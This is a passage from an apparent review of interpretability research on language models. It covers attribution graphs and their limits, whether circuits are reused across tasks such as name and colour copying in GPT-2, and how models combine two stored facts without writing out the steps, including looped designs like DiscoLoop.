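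Patel and colleagues tested the pipeline on 100 questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. Of the other three, two contained relevant features that the pipeline failed to group, and one had no such features after pruning. Setting the intermediate features to zero made the correct answer less probable, and doubling them made it more probable.

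Some of the 97 graphs came from questions that the model answered incorrectly, so a graph does not always show successful reasoning. A model can activate "Texas" without getting from Texas to Austin. GPT-5 mini received the question and the model's top three predictions, which could have suggested what groups to expect. It did not receive the edges, or the layer and token where each feature was active. Its groups therefore reflect similar meanings, and the evidence connecting them to the computation comes from the steering test. On arithmetic, where the important differences between features are more exact, its labels were too coarse to reveal the known circuit.

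All three methods recover something like the original groups for state capitals, so those groups probably don't just reflect one team's preference. But state capitals were already the best-known example, and the concepts involved have obvious names. A circuit whose steps don't correspond to familiar words would be a harder test.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas graph therefore shows that a two-step circuit can exist, but it doesn't show how often the model uses one.

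Freezing attention is a serious limitation. When Ameisen and colleagues graphed Haiku's response to the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph correctly linked "Sally" features to "say Sally" features but left out why the model attended to "Sally", which is the central part of an induction circuit. Their graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War had a similar problem. It traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

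Error nodes hide other parts of the computation. They affect later features but have no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace what led to them. One prompt was a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers could see features for refusing the request but couldn't trace what had activated them.

The number of steps in a graph also depends on the type of transcoder used to build it. On average, routes from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...", the separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but the model itself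 may strengthen the concept gradually over many layers. The number of steps is therefore an unreliable measure of computational hierarchy.

Researchers can partly check the graphs by intervening on the model. In the 18-layer model, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the original and replacement models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. Their method guarantees some of the agreement because it holds the changed values fixed over a range of layers, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

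### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so it can't show that a circuit works in general or that different tasks share it. Researchers can calculate connections that don't depend on the prompt by taking the dot product of one feature's output vectors with another's input vector. But millions of features share a residual stream, and many unrelated ones have large dot products by accident. A connection between two features has no effect if they never fire together.

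Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by giving more weight to pairs of features that fire together. This made many connections easier to interpret, but it tends to miss suppression, because if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together.

They had more success when they studied only the features involved in adding numbers up to 99. For 36 + 59, Haiku uses one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates features for totals that end in 5, and these combine with features for totals near 92 to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the correct tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered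 91. The first result may therefore fit this interpretation partly by luck. The connections were consistent across the full set of sums, which is better evidence of a general circuit than a graph for one sum.

### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons are parts of the model itself, unlike a transcoder's features, which are learned approximations. Researchers mostly avoided building circuits from neurons because individual neurons are hard to interpret and seemed likely to produce very large circuits. Arora and colleagues cite their earlier 2026 finding that circuits made of neurons can be about as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. If so, researchers may be able to find a small circuit without training a dictionary, which would avoid the errors a dictionary introduces.

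Circuits built from neurons still need approximations. *ADAG* freezes the model's nonlinear operations when it calculates each neuron's importance, and it ignores effects on where attention heads attend. Neurons are also harder to label from nearby text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted for most of what drove a neuron only in the first three layers. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features much easier to interpret than neurons. A circuit of neurons can therefore be small and still consist of parts that are difficult to understand.

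Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, combined neurons and heads in a circuit for subject–verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet", neurons at "keys" register the plural, an attention head carries that information to the last token, and neurons there help to produce "are". The researchers used two tests on Pythia models:

- *Necessity* is how much of the preference for the correct verb disappears when they replace the neurons' activations with average values.
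- *Sufficiency* is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they take the activations from the matching sentence with "key". If the preference is 3 for one sentence and −3 for the other, a change from 3 to 0 is a sufficiency of 50%.

In the fully trained Pythia 1B, 18 neurons and one head captured most of the agreement signal. The same circuit worked for sentences with relative clauses and for examples from Wikipedia. This result is stronger than a graph for one prompt, although it covers only one grammatical rule in a small model.

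### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Pythia 1B learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of its training and stayed accurate, but the circuit it used for this kept changing. Early on, two heads carried the subject's number to the verb. Later, a different head did this, while many of the same neurons still supplied the information. The same behaviour can therefore come from different circuits, and testing the model's answers would not have detected the change.

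More than one circuit can also fit a model at a single point in training. Suppose two heads both carry the subject's number. A circuit that includes either head reproduces the behaviour without the other. Removing one head has no effect because the other still works, so researchers who tested whether each head is necessary separately would wrongly dismiss both.

For the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B, the human version of the graph has 21 features in five supernodes, while Birardi and Paulo's has 458 features in eight. The two were almost equally good at redirecting answers to Austin. A successful swap therefore shows that a group contains enough of the right features, but not that its boundary is correct or that every member matters. Researchers would have to test features individually to establish that. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes at once, and used whichever layer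 gave the largest effect.

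## Are the same circuits reused for different tasks?

Models reuse some parts for different tasks, most clearly the attention heads that copy a word from the prompt. Evidence that they reuse larger circuits comes mainly from pairs of tasks that need similar steps. The answer depends on how researchers measure reuse, because a model can use the same head for different purposes in two tasks, or carry out the same step with different heads.

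Whether tasks share circuits matters for understanding a model one circuit at a time. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if every task had its own circuit, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

### Three ways to measure reuse

The simplest measure is *overlap*, the share of components that two circuits have in common. For circuits *A* and *B*, researchers use two versions:

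*intersection over union = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

*intersection over minimum = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)*.

If a circuit of 10 heads lies entirely inside one of 40, the first score is 0.25 and the second is 1. Large circuits also overlap by chance. Two random selections that each contain a fraction *p* of a model's components have an intersection over union of about *p*/(2 − *p*). That is 0.01 for circuits with 2% of the components, but 0.25 for circuits with 40%.

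*Transfer* is a more demanding test. Researchers take a circuit or an intervention that works on one task and try it on another. They can also *combine* two circuits and check whether the result does both tasks, or a third task that neither circuit could do alone. Success on the third task is easy to misread, because the model the circuits came from may already have been able to do it.

### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

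Merullo and colleagues started with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small for sentences that mention two people and end with one giving something to the other. If the two are Matthew and Robert, and the sentence ends "Robert gave a ring to", the answer is "Matthew". Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads and preferred the correct name in every test sentence. It works in three steps:

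1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads register that "Robert" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads pick up this signal and change the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to "Robert".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Matthew", and copy it to the output.

One further head, the negative mover head, attends to "Robert" and lowers its score directly.

In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt starts with a solved example. It might then describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. This task has little to do with names or gifts, but it also requires the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

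The researchers used *path patching* to find the heads involved. They ran the model on two slightly different prompts and copied one head's output from the first run into the second, letting the change reach only one chosen destination, such as the final scores or the queries of the mover heads. They started from the output and worked backwards through the model.

The colour circuit also starts by detecting a repeated word, here "pencil". "Content gatherer" heads then carry information about the pencil to the last token, and mover heads use it to choose which colour to copy. The repeated word therefore marks what to look for, whereas in the names task it marks what to avoid. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Accuracy stayed at about 50% when they did the same to three randomly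 chosen heads from those layers.

The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads and shared 25 of them, an overlap of 78%. The other seven were three inhibition heads and the negative mover head in the names circuit, and three content gatherers in the colour circuit. Random selections of the same sizes from 384 heads would share only about two, so the overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Repairing the colour circuit

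GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although its answer was always one of the three colours on offer. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave no useful signal about which to avoid. Merullo and colleagues made these heads and the negative mover head divide their attention between the two wrong colours:

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy (%) |
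|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| Negative mover head | 78.1 |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5 |
| All four | 93.7 |

The change introduced no new mistakes.

The researchers needed to know the wrong answers in order to direct the heads to them, which makes this result less surprising. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so aiming it at the wrong colours was very likely to help. The mover heads, which the researchers did not adjust, provide better evidence of reuse. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads thus had the same effect on the mover heads for colours as for names, as one would expect of a reusable part.

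### How far the overlap extends

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because its strategy already looked similar to the one for the names task, so the 78% overlap can't be taken as typical. They also compared these circuits with those for two other tasks in the same model. One task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. MLPs do most of the computation for this task, and only 4 of its circuit's 18 components appeared in the colour circuit and 3 in the names circuit.

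The other task was to name a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in its circuit appeared in both of the original circuits, and all four were mover heads. A head that copies "Matthew" from the position of "Matthew" can apparently also extract "Paris" from the position of "France", once early MLPs have added information about the country there. The head's output therefore depends on the information earlier layers have added at the position it reads.

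In larger models, the same heads were less likely to appear in both circuits. The ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task included five shared heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of XL's top ten heads for the name task also behaved as mover heads on the colour task, and a fifth behaved as a negative mover head. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more routes to the same result. If so, both tasks may use the same method but different copies of the necessary parts. Their analysis of the larger models was preliminary and did not trace the full circuits.

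Later work also finds different amounts of overlap for strong and weak components. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports an overlap of about 20% between grammar and arithmetic circuits in Gemma-9B when weaker heads are included, but very little among the strongest heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads. These sets repeatedly contained a common component that also worked for other families of relations, so a low overlap score doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

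### Separate subnetworks for separate subroutines

Part of a network is easier to reuse if it can work independently of the rest of a task. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether networks that learn a two-part rule compute the two parts separately. In one task, a network has to pick the odd one out of four images. In three of the images, one shape is inside another and touches it, while the fourth image breaks this rule. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could compare each image with a single template that covers both conditions. Either method can solve the task, so accuracy alone can't show which one a network uses.

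The researchers used the following procedure:

1. Train a network until it solves the full task.
2. Freeze the weights, and learn a mask that keeps as few of them as possible while still computing one condition, such as "inside".
3. Test this subnetwork on examples where the odd image breaks only the "inside" condition, and on examples where it breaks only the "touching" condition.
4. Remove the subnetwork from the full network and repeat both tests.

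If the network computes the conditions separately, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" and the remaining network should do better on "touching". A network with a single template should show no difference in either test.

They applied this to two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and to BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT. They left out a vision transformer because it didn't learn the image tasks well enough. BERT-Small had to find the sentence that broke a rule about grammatical agreement. The differences were generally in the direction that separate subnetworks would produce, but the strength of the evidence varied. When ResNet50 learned a rule about contact and the number of shapes, it had a small, separate subnetwork for contact, but its computation of number was more spread out.

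Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so it might produce a useful subnetwork even where the original network had none. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. All but three sets of results differed significantly from this control, and the one for number was among the three that did not.

Pretraining BERT-Small on ordinary text made separate subnetworks more consistent, but pretraining the image networks on images had no such benefit. The BERT-Small result is encouraging for language models, but the model is tiny and the researchers had to specify each subroutine before looking for it.

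A network that has a separate subnetwork for a subtask may not reuse it in other tasks. Lepori and colleagues trained each network on a single rule, so they couldn't test whether the subnetwork for "touching" would be reused in another rule. They cite a 2021 study by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber that came closer to such a test. It found different subnetworks for addition and multiplication in one network. It also found that subnetworks that solved one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on other portions, which suggests that the network had not learned parts it could freely recombine.

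### Ten operations on strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied a single model that had learned ten related operations. It was a transformer with 58 million parameters, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder writes the output. The researchers trained it on PCFG SET, an artificial dataset with about 83,000 training examples. Six of the operations change a single string:

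| Operation | Output for "A B C D" |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them or delete one. The model's accuracy was above 95% on the first six and between 83% and 99% on these four.

For each operation, the researchers learned a mask over individual activations in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model. The mask kept as few activations as possible while reproducing the model's output, and replaced the rest with their average values. They tested the method on small transformers built with Tracr, a program that turns known rules into weights, and it recovered the correct circuits exactly.

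Transfer often worked in only one direction. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy, with the repeat circuit reaching 90%, but the copy circuit could not do the other operations reliably. It was the smallest of the ten circuits, and most of it was contained in the others. One would expect this if the other operations used copying as a step, but the overlap doesn't prove that they do.

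Transfer scores can overstate how well a circuit performs a different task, because different operations often produce the same symbols. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 for agreement with the full model, where 1 is complete agreement, but it scored only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different outputs.

Ranking the circuits by overlap gave a different order from ranking them by how well they transferred to other tasks. Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union between 0.20 and 0.30. For reverse, swap and shift it was between 0.36 and 0.42, but these three circuits did worse on other tasks than the rest. Some of the overlap could also be due to chance. The largest circuit kept 39% of the model's activations, and two random selections of that size would have an intersection over union of about 0.24, though it would be lower for smaller selections.

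Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do echo alone, but their union got 78% of echo examples right. The union of the swap and reverse circuits got 33% on shift. However, a union was often less accurate than one of its circuits alone. On reverse, the reverse circuit got 96% and the swap circuit 27%, while their union got 45%.

Mondorf and colleagues interpret the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. A simpler explanation is that each circuit restored activations that echo needs and the other circuit lacked. The full model, which is the largest possible union of circuits, could already do echo. The 78% result therefore shows that the two circuits together contain much of what echo needs, but not that the model performs echo by combining repeat with reverse.

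### Joining 39 circuits in a speech model

*CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) combined many more circuits, but it studied HuBERT, a transformer that processes recorded speech, so its results don't directly concern language models trained on text. Mondorf and colleagues used Tracr models only to check their method, though *CircuitTree* describes their experiments as limited to those models.

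One study began with 39 circuits, 15 for vowels and 24 for consonants, each of which detects whether a particular sound is present in a syllable. Taking a plain union of them worked poorly because some circuits kept only 2% to 3% of the weights while others kept 15% to 20%, so the denser circuits dominated. A weight that one circuit needed could also interfere with another circuit.

Wei and colleagues rescaled the circuits to compensate for their different densities, then went through the model's components one at a time. They merged the circuits' versions of a component only if no circuit's score fell by more than 0.02. They merged circuits in pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on up a tree. If a merge failed near the top, the smaller groups below could still share that component. After merging, the vowel circuits identified the vowel correctly 81.8% of the time, compared with 82.3% before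 merging and 86.4% for the full HuBERT model.

For whole syllables, another circuit determined whether the consonant or the vowel came first, and a fixed template put the two sounds in that order. Accuracy was 64.8% with the merged circuits and 66.0% with separate ones. At least some of the circuits shared 99.5% of the components, and the whole group shared 30.3%.

None of the 39 circuits could transcribe a syllable by itself. That ability came from the ordering circuit and the template, which worked slightly better with the unmerged circuits. The experiment is better evidence that many circuits can coexist in one network with little loss of performance than that HuBERT combines them this way. The 99.5% figure also needs care, because circuits count as sharing a weight matrix if they can all tolerate the combined set of weights from it, even if they depend on entirely different weights in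 that matrix.

### Several functions in one head

The same problem affects measures of overlap based on whole heads and MLPs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B that were in the circuits for every task compared. Fourteen were complete MLP blocks, which count as shared even if the tasks use different features within them. The other three were heads. One attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they contribute nothing. The other two attended to relevant words in every task, which looks more like real reuse.

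In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for separate functions inside single heads of GPT-2 Small. They used *singular value decomposition*, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. They learned a mask that kept only the parts needed for a task. On the names task, keeping about 9% of the parts gave 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. The method worked less well for predicting years, with an exact-match score of 33%, compared with 77% for names.

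One of the heads that copies names contained several parts with apparently different functions. One part separated names from words for actions, such as "gave". Another responded strongly to names, often more strongly at their first mention. The strongest part responded almost entirely to the first token of the text, and similar parts appeared in other heads. Two tasks that use this head could therefore rely on different functions within it, and one function could be spread over several heads.

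These parts may not be the model's natural units, because singular value decomposition divides any matrix into perpendicular parts, even if the matrix's functions are not perpendicular. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each part causes, but they could reverse the model's choice of pronoun every time by intervening on directions that favour "he" or "she".

A head shared between tasks can also play a different role in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen: the head may respond to different facts, or its output may affect later components differently. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium show why both matter. They were active on both names and colours, but helped only with names until Merullo and colleagues changed where the heads attended.

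In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) claim to have found that clean modules are rarer in ordinary language than in artificial tasks, as one might expect. But they give modularity scores only for the language tasks, so the two kinds of task can't be compared. Their method also leaves out attention heads, which makes it a poor basis for judging how separate a model's circuits are.

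### A common format for results

A circuit is easier to reuse if it produces its result in a form that many other circuits can use. With 20 circuits that produce results and 20 that use them, 400 connections would be needed if each pair had its own format, but only 40 if they all shared one.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) proposes that Claude has something like a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of the brain in which a small set of representations becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. For example, people have access to an image that comes to mind but not to the adjustments their brains make to their posture (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026).

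The researchers look for such representations with a *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how internal activations affect what the model eventually outputs, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening one direction makes the model more likely to output "Texas" in many unrelated texts, the lens associates that direction with "Texas". A direction that leads to the word in only one prompt counts for less because of the averaging. The logit lens, by contrast, treats every layer as if it already used the last layer's format.

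The researchers call the resulting set of representations the *J-space*. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate it in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is not entirely independent, because they discussed the research with Lindsey while it was under way and their questions influenced the final report.

A shared space of this kind would help explain how circuits could work together without a dedicated connection between each pair. In the Dallas example, one circuit could identify Texas and put the result in the shared space. Separate circuits for capitals, governors or laws could then use it without each needing its own way of getting from Dallas to Texas. This is an interpretation of the finding, and the lens alone cannot establish it, because the lens selects representations by their effect on words,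 and a representation can affect the next word without serving as input to several circuits. The decisive test is whether changing a single concept in the space changes the answers to many kinds of question in the appropriate way.

Even when two components share a format, one cannot use the other's result if it is computed too late. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this is why GPT-2 Medium did not use its inhibition heads properly on the colours task. The content gatherers, which supply information about the object in question, are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information may be incomplete when the inhibition heads run. A deeper model could have more inhibition heads in later layers, and a looped model, which runs the same layers more than once, could use the existing ones on a second pass.

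## Can models combine two stored facts without writing out the steps?

Large models can often combine two stored facts without writing out the steps, and the newest ones do this much better than models from a few years ago. Success depends heavily on which facts are involved. Small models fail when the second fact appeared in training only by itself, because they store it in layers that come before the point where they need to look it up.

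Researchers call each fact in such a chain a *hop*, and they call the reasoning *latent* when the model has to answer immediately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

Two-hop questions are the clearest test of composition because researchers can check each part of the claim separately. They can ask about each fact alone to confirm that the model knows both. They can also invent the facts, which ensures that the training text never combined them. This is difficult to ensure with real facts. Many documents mention "Imagine", Lennon and Ono together, so a model could answer that example from memory. Finally, the correct route passes through a known bridge entity, so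 researchers can look for that entity inside the model and replace it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas in the Dallas example.

### Early results

In 2023, Press and colleagues proposed measuring the *compositionality gap*, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both single questions. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions but answers only 60 of the combined ones, the gap is 40%. They found a large gap in several models. In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for latent two-hop reasoning in pretrained models. The results varied so much between subjects that Balesni and colleagues describe the evidence as inconclusive.

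Biran and colleagues (2024) found that many of the failures occurred because the model's later layers didn't use the bridge entity, even though the model had identified it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones improved the answers. This gives the earlier layers access to a bridge entity that they would otherwise never receive.

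Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial facts. The models learned to combine facts only when training continued long after they had memorized the examples, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) recount in *DiscoLoop* that even then, the models completely failed to combine facts that had never been part of a combination during training.

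### Which facts a small model can combine

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out what goes wrong in these cases. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random links to other entities, making 40,000 facts. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on all the facts, one at a time.

The training data also contained 273,600 two-hop questions with answers, but the researchers built these from only 38,000 of the facts. Call these facts *practised*, and call the remaining 2,000, which the model saw only as single facts, *isolated*. The test questions were all new combinations:

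| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% |

The model had stored every one of these facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the zero scores. It could combine two facts even if the first had appeared only on its own in training, as long as training had included examples that used the second in combination with another fact.

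The model soon memorized the training questions. At that point, the logit lens showed the answer becoming probable before the bridge entity had clearly formed. The model was therefore recalling whole answers. Accuracy later rose on new combinations of practised facts, and then on questions with an isolated first fact. The two failing groups never improved during the 3.5 million training steps.

### Swapping one route to the bridge for another

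Each question consists of three tokens: a starting entity, a first relation and a second relation. In the trained model, the bridge entity was readable at the first relation token by layer 5. After that layer, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the second relation token, so the first hop ends and the second begins at roughly layer 5.

Zhang and colleagues swapped vectors at layer 5 to test whether the model represents an entity in the same way regardless of which facts lead to it. Suppose Ann's sister is Beth, Carl's boss is also Beth, and Beth lives in Delhi. The question is "Ann, sister, city". The researchers replace the vector that "Ann, sister" produced with the one from "Carl, boss" and check whether the model still answers "Delhi". It should do so only if both vectors represent Beth in a form that the later layers can use.

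The test would be meaningless if the answer was already present at the last token, so the researchers also replaced that token's vector with one from a question that had a different answer. In another test, they replaced the bridge vector with random noise. This made the model perform worse, which confirmed that it was using the bridge vector.

Early in training, the swaps mostly failed. Swaps with vectors from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to combine those facts. Swaps with vectors from isolated facts began to work later, at about the time the model began to answer questions with an isolated first fact. The matching times are only a correlation, but the swaps show that the trained model can continue from Beth whether the vector comes from a practised fact or an isolated one. This explains why the first fact doesn't need practice in combinations. Once an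 isolated fact produces the usual vector for Beth, the model can complete the second hop.

### A fact stored too low in the network

The second fact is different because the model can learn it in the lower layers. When the training example is "Beth, city, Delhi", Beth is one of the input tokens, so the lower layers can find Delhi immediately. The upper layers only have to pass it on to the output, so they don't need to learn where Beth lives.

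The question "Ann, sister, city" doesn't mention Beth. The model takes until layer 5 to identify her, so it has to look up her city in layers 6 to 8. If her city is a practised fact, those layers have already learned it, because other training questions required it there. An isolated fact is stored only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the model identifies Beth.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by blocking attention between tokens in three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity in the lower layers hurt accuracy, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge entity's position had little effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy almost to zero in layers 6 to 8.

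The researchers got stronger evidence by repairing the model. They collected vectors for entities and relations at layer 5 and used them to teach the isolated facts directly to layers 6 to 8. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact rose substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions about the isolated facts. If the model had simply lacked a general method for combining facts, teaching single facts to its upper layers shouldn't have helped.

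### Running the same layers twice

A looped model avoids the storage problem. In Zhang and colleagues' version, four layers process the input, and then the same four layers process their own output. The first pass can find Beth and the second can find Delhi, even if the model stores both facts in the same place.

This model succeeded on all four kinds of question. In the main results, it scored 97% when a practised fact was followed by an isolated one, and 84% when both were isolated. An appendix reports 60% for two isolated facts, so it is more certain that accuracy improved than by how much. The same kind of model scored 79% and 66% on these two kinds of question when the facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and were expressed in ordinary language.

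Looping also changes how the model represents the bridge entity. In the standard model, the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the first-layer vector for the same entity when it appears in the input. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. Sharing the layers pushed the model towards a common format for entities given in the input and entities it infers.

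The isolated facts in this experiment were only 5% of the total, and they concerned entities that also appeared in many practised facts. Fu and colleagues ran a harder test with two separate groups of 500 entities. Their model learned every individual fact about both groups, but was trained on two-hop questions about only the first. A looped model answered 71.1% of new questions correctly for the first group and 8.3% for the second.

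The same layers were available on both passes, so storage couldn't explain this failure. The first pass had also found the bridge entity, giving it a probability of almost 1 in both groups at the position where it should appear. But the vector's cosine similarity with that entity's ordinary token vector was only about 0.3. The second pass therefore received a vector from which researchers could read "Beth", but which was quite unlike the one the layers normally received as input for "Beth".

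Fu and colleagues corrected the form without retraining the model. Between the two passes, they replaced the vector *h* at the bridge position with

*(1 − α)h + αe*,

where *e* is the token vector, suitably rescaled, of whichever entity the model considered most probable at that point. With *α* at 0.1, accuracy for the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, it approached 100% for both groups. The correct bridge entity had been readable all along, so this is a particularly clear case in which information is present but the model can't use it properly.

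Their new design, DiscoLoop, makes a similar correction automatically at every token. After each pass except the last, it calculates the probability of every token in the vocabulary, averages the tokens' vectors, weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to the residual stream. DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on both groups. When the facts were written as English sentences, such as "Finley's teacher is Anya", it got about 95% of the second group right, while an ordinary looped model still failed. It also did well on three-hop questions.

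It is less clear how much this would help a model trained on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained three 440-million-parameter models on web pages and mathematics, and DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for ordinary looping. The difference is small, each model was trained only once, and the benchmarks don't isolate two-hop reasoning. The correction is also simplest when each entity is a single token, because a name that spans several tokens has no single vector to restore.

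### Do large models take the hops in order?

The explanation so far depends on a model finding the bridge entity before the answer. Liu and colleagues dispute that this holds in general for models trained on ordinary text. They tested Llama 3 8B and an older open model, GPT-J-6B, on questions from MQuAKE that link two, three or four facts.

The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out what a vector contained. It copies the vector into a placeholder in a different prompt and lets the model continue writing. If the model then writes about Japan, the vector probably contained information about Japan. Using questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers recorded the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain became readable.

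If the hops follow the order of the layers, the first bridge entity should become readable before the answer. These are the average layers, before the researchers filtered out unreliable readings. The bridge figures come from the last token of the entity named in the question, and the answer figures from the question's last token:

| Hops | Llama 3 8B, first bridge | Llama 3 8B, answer | GPT-J-6B, first bridge | GPT-J-6B, answer |
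|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

For two hops, the order is as expected in both models. For three hops, the answer becomes readable after the first bridge entity but before the second in both models. For four hops in Llama, the answer becomes readable before the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call *layer-order inversion*.

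Liu and colleagues explain this as recall followed by extraction. The model's early layers recall many facts related to a question at once, including some from the end of the chain. For example, a question that ends by asking for an official language might trigger recall of "English" before the model has identified the country. They compare this early recall to intuition. Attention in the later layers then picks out the answer.

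They tested the idea by corrupting individual activations and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the entity named in the question, especially in longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, those early activations at the last few tokens mattered much less, so the stronger model seems to depend less on this kind of intuition.

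These results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues', because the order held for two hops. But they are a reason not to assume that models resolve the steps of longer chains in successive layers. The evidence is limited in places, since GPT-J correctly answered both the full question and all its single facts for only 42 four-hop questions. An answer can also be readable early because it is a good guess, even though the model still needs the bridge entity to confirm it. Csordás and colleagues' depth score did not rise with the number of linked facts, which is consistent with the idea that models don't simply use more layers for longer chains.

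Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models similar to GPT-2 to combine chains of two, three and four facts without writing out the steps. The models learned the task, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts in the chain, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Starting with easier questions reduced the amount of data needed, but longer chains still required more.

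### New facts in existing models

The experiments with invented entities do not show whether a model that has already learned from ordinary text would do better. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four such models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on new facts. They invented 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine two facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

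The models learned the single facts and answered most of the new two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance.

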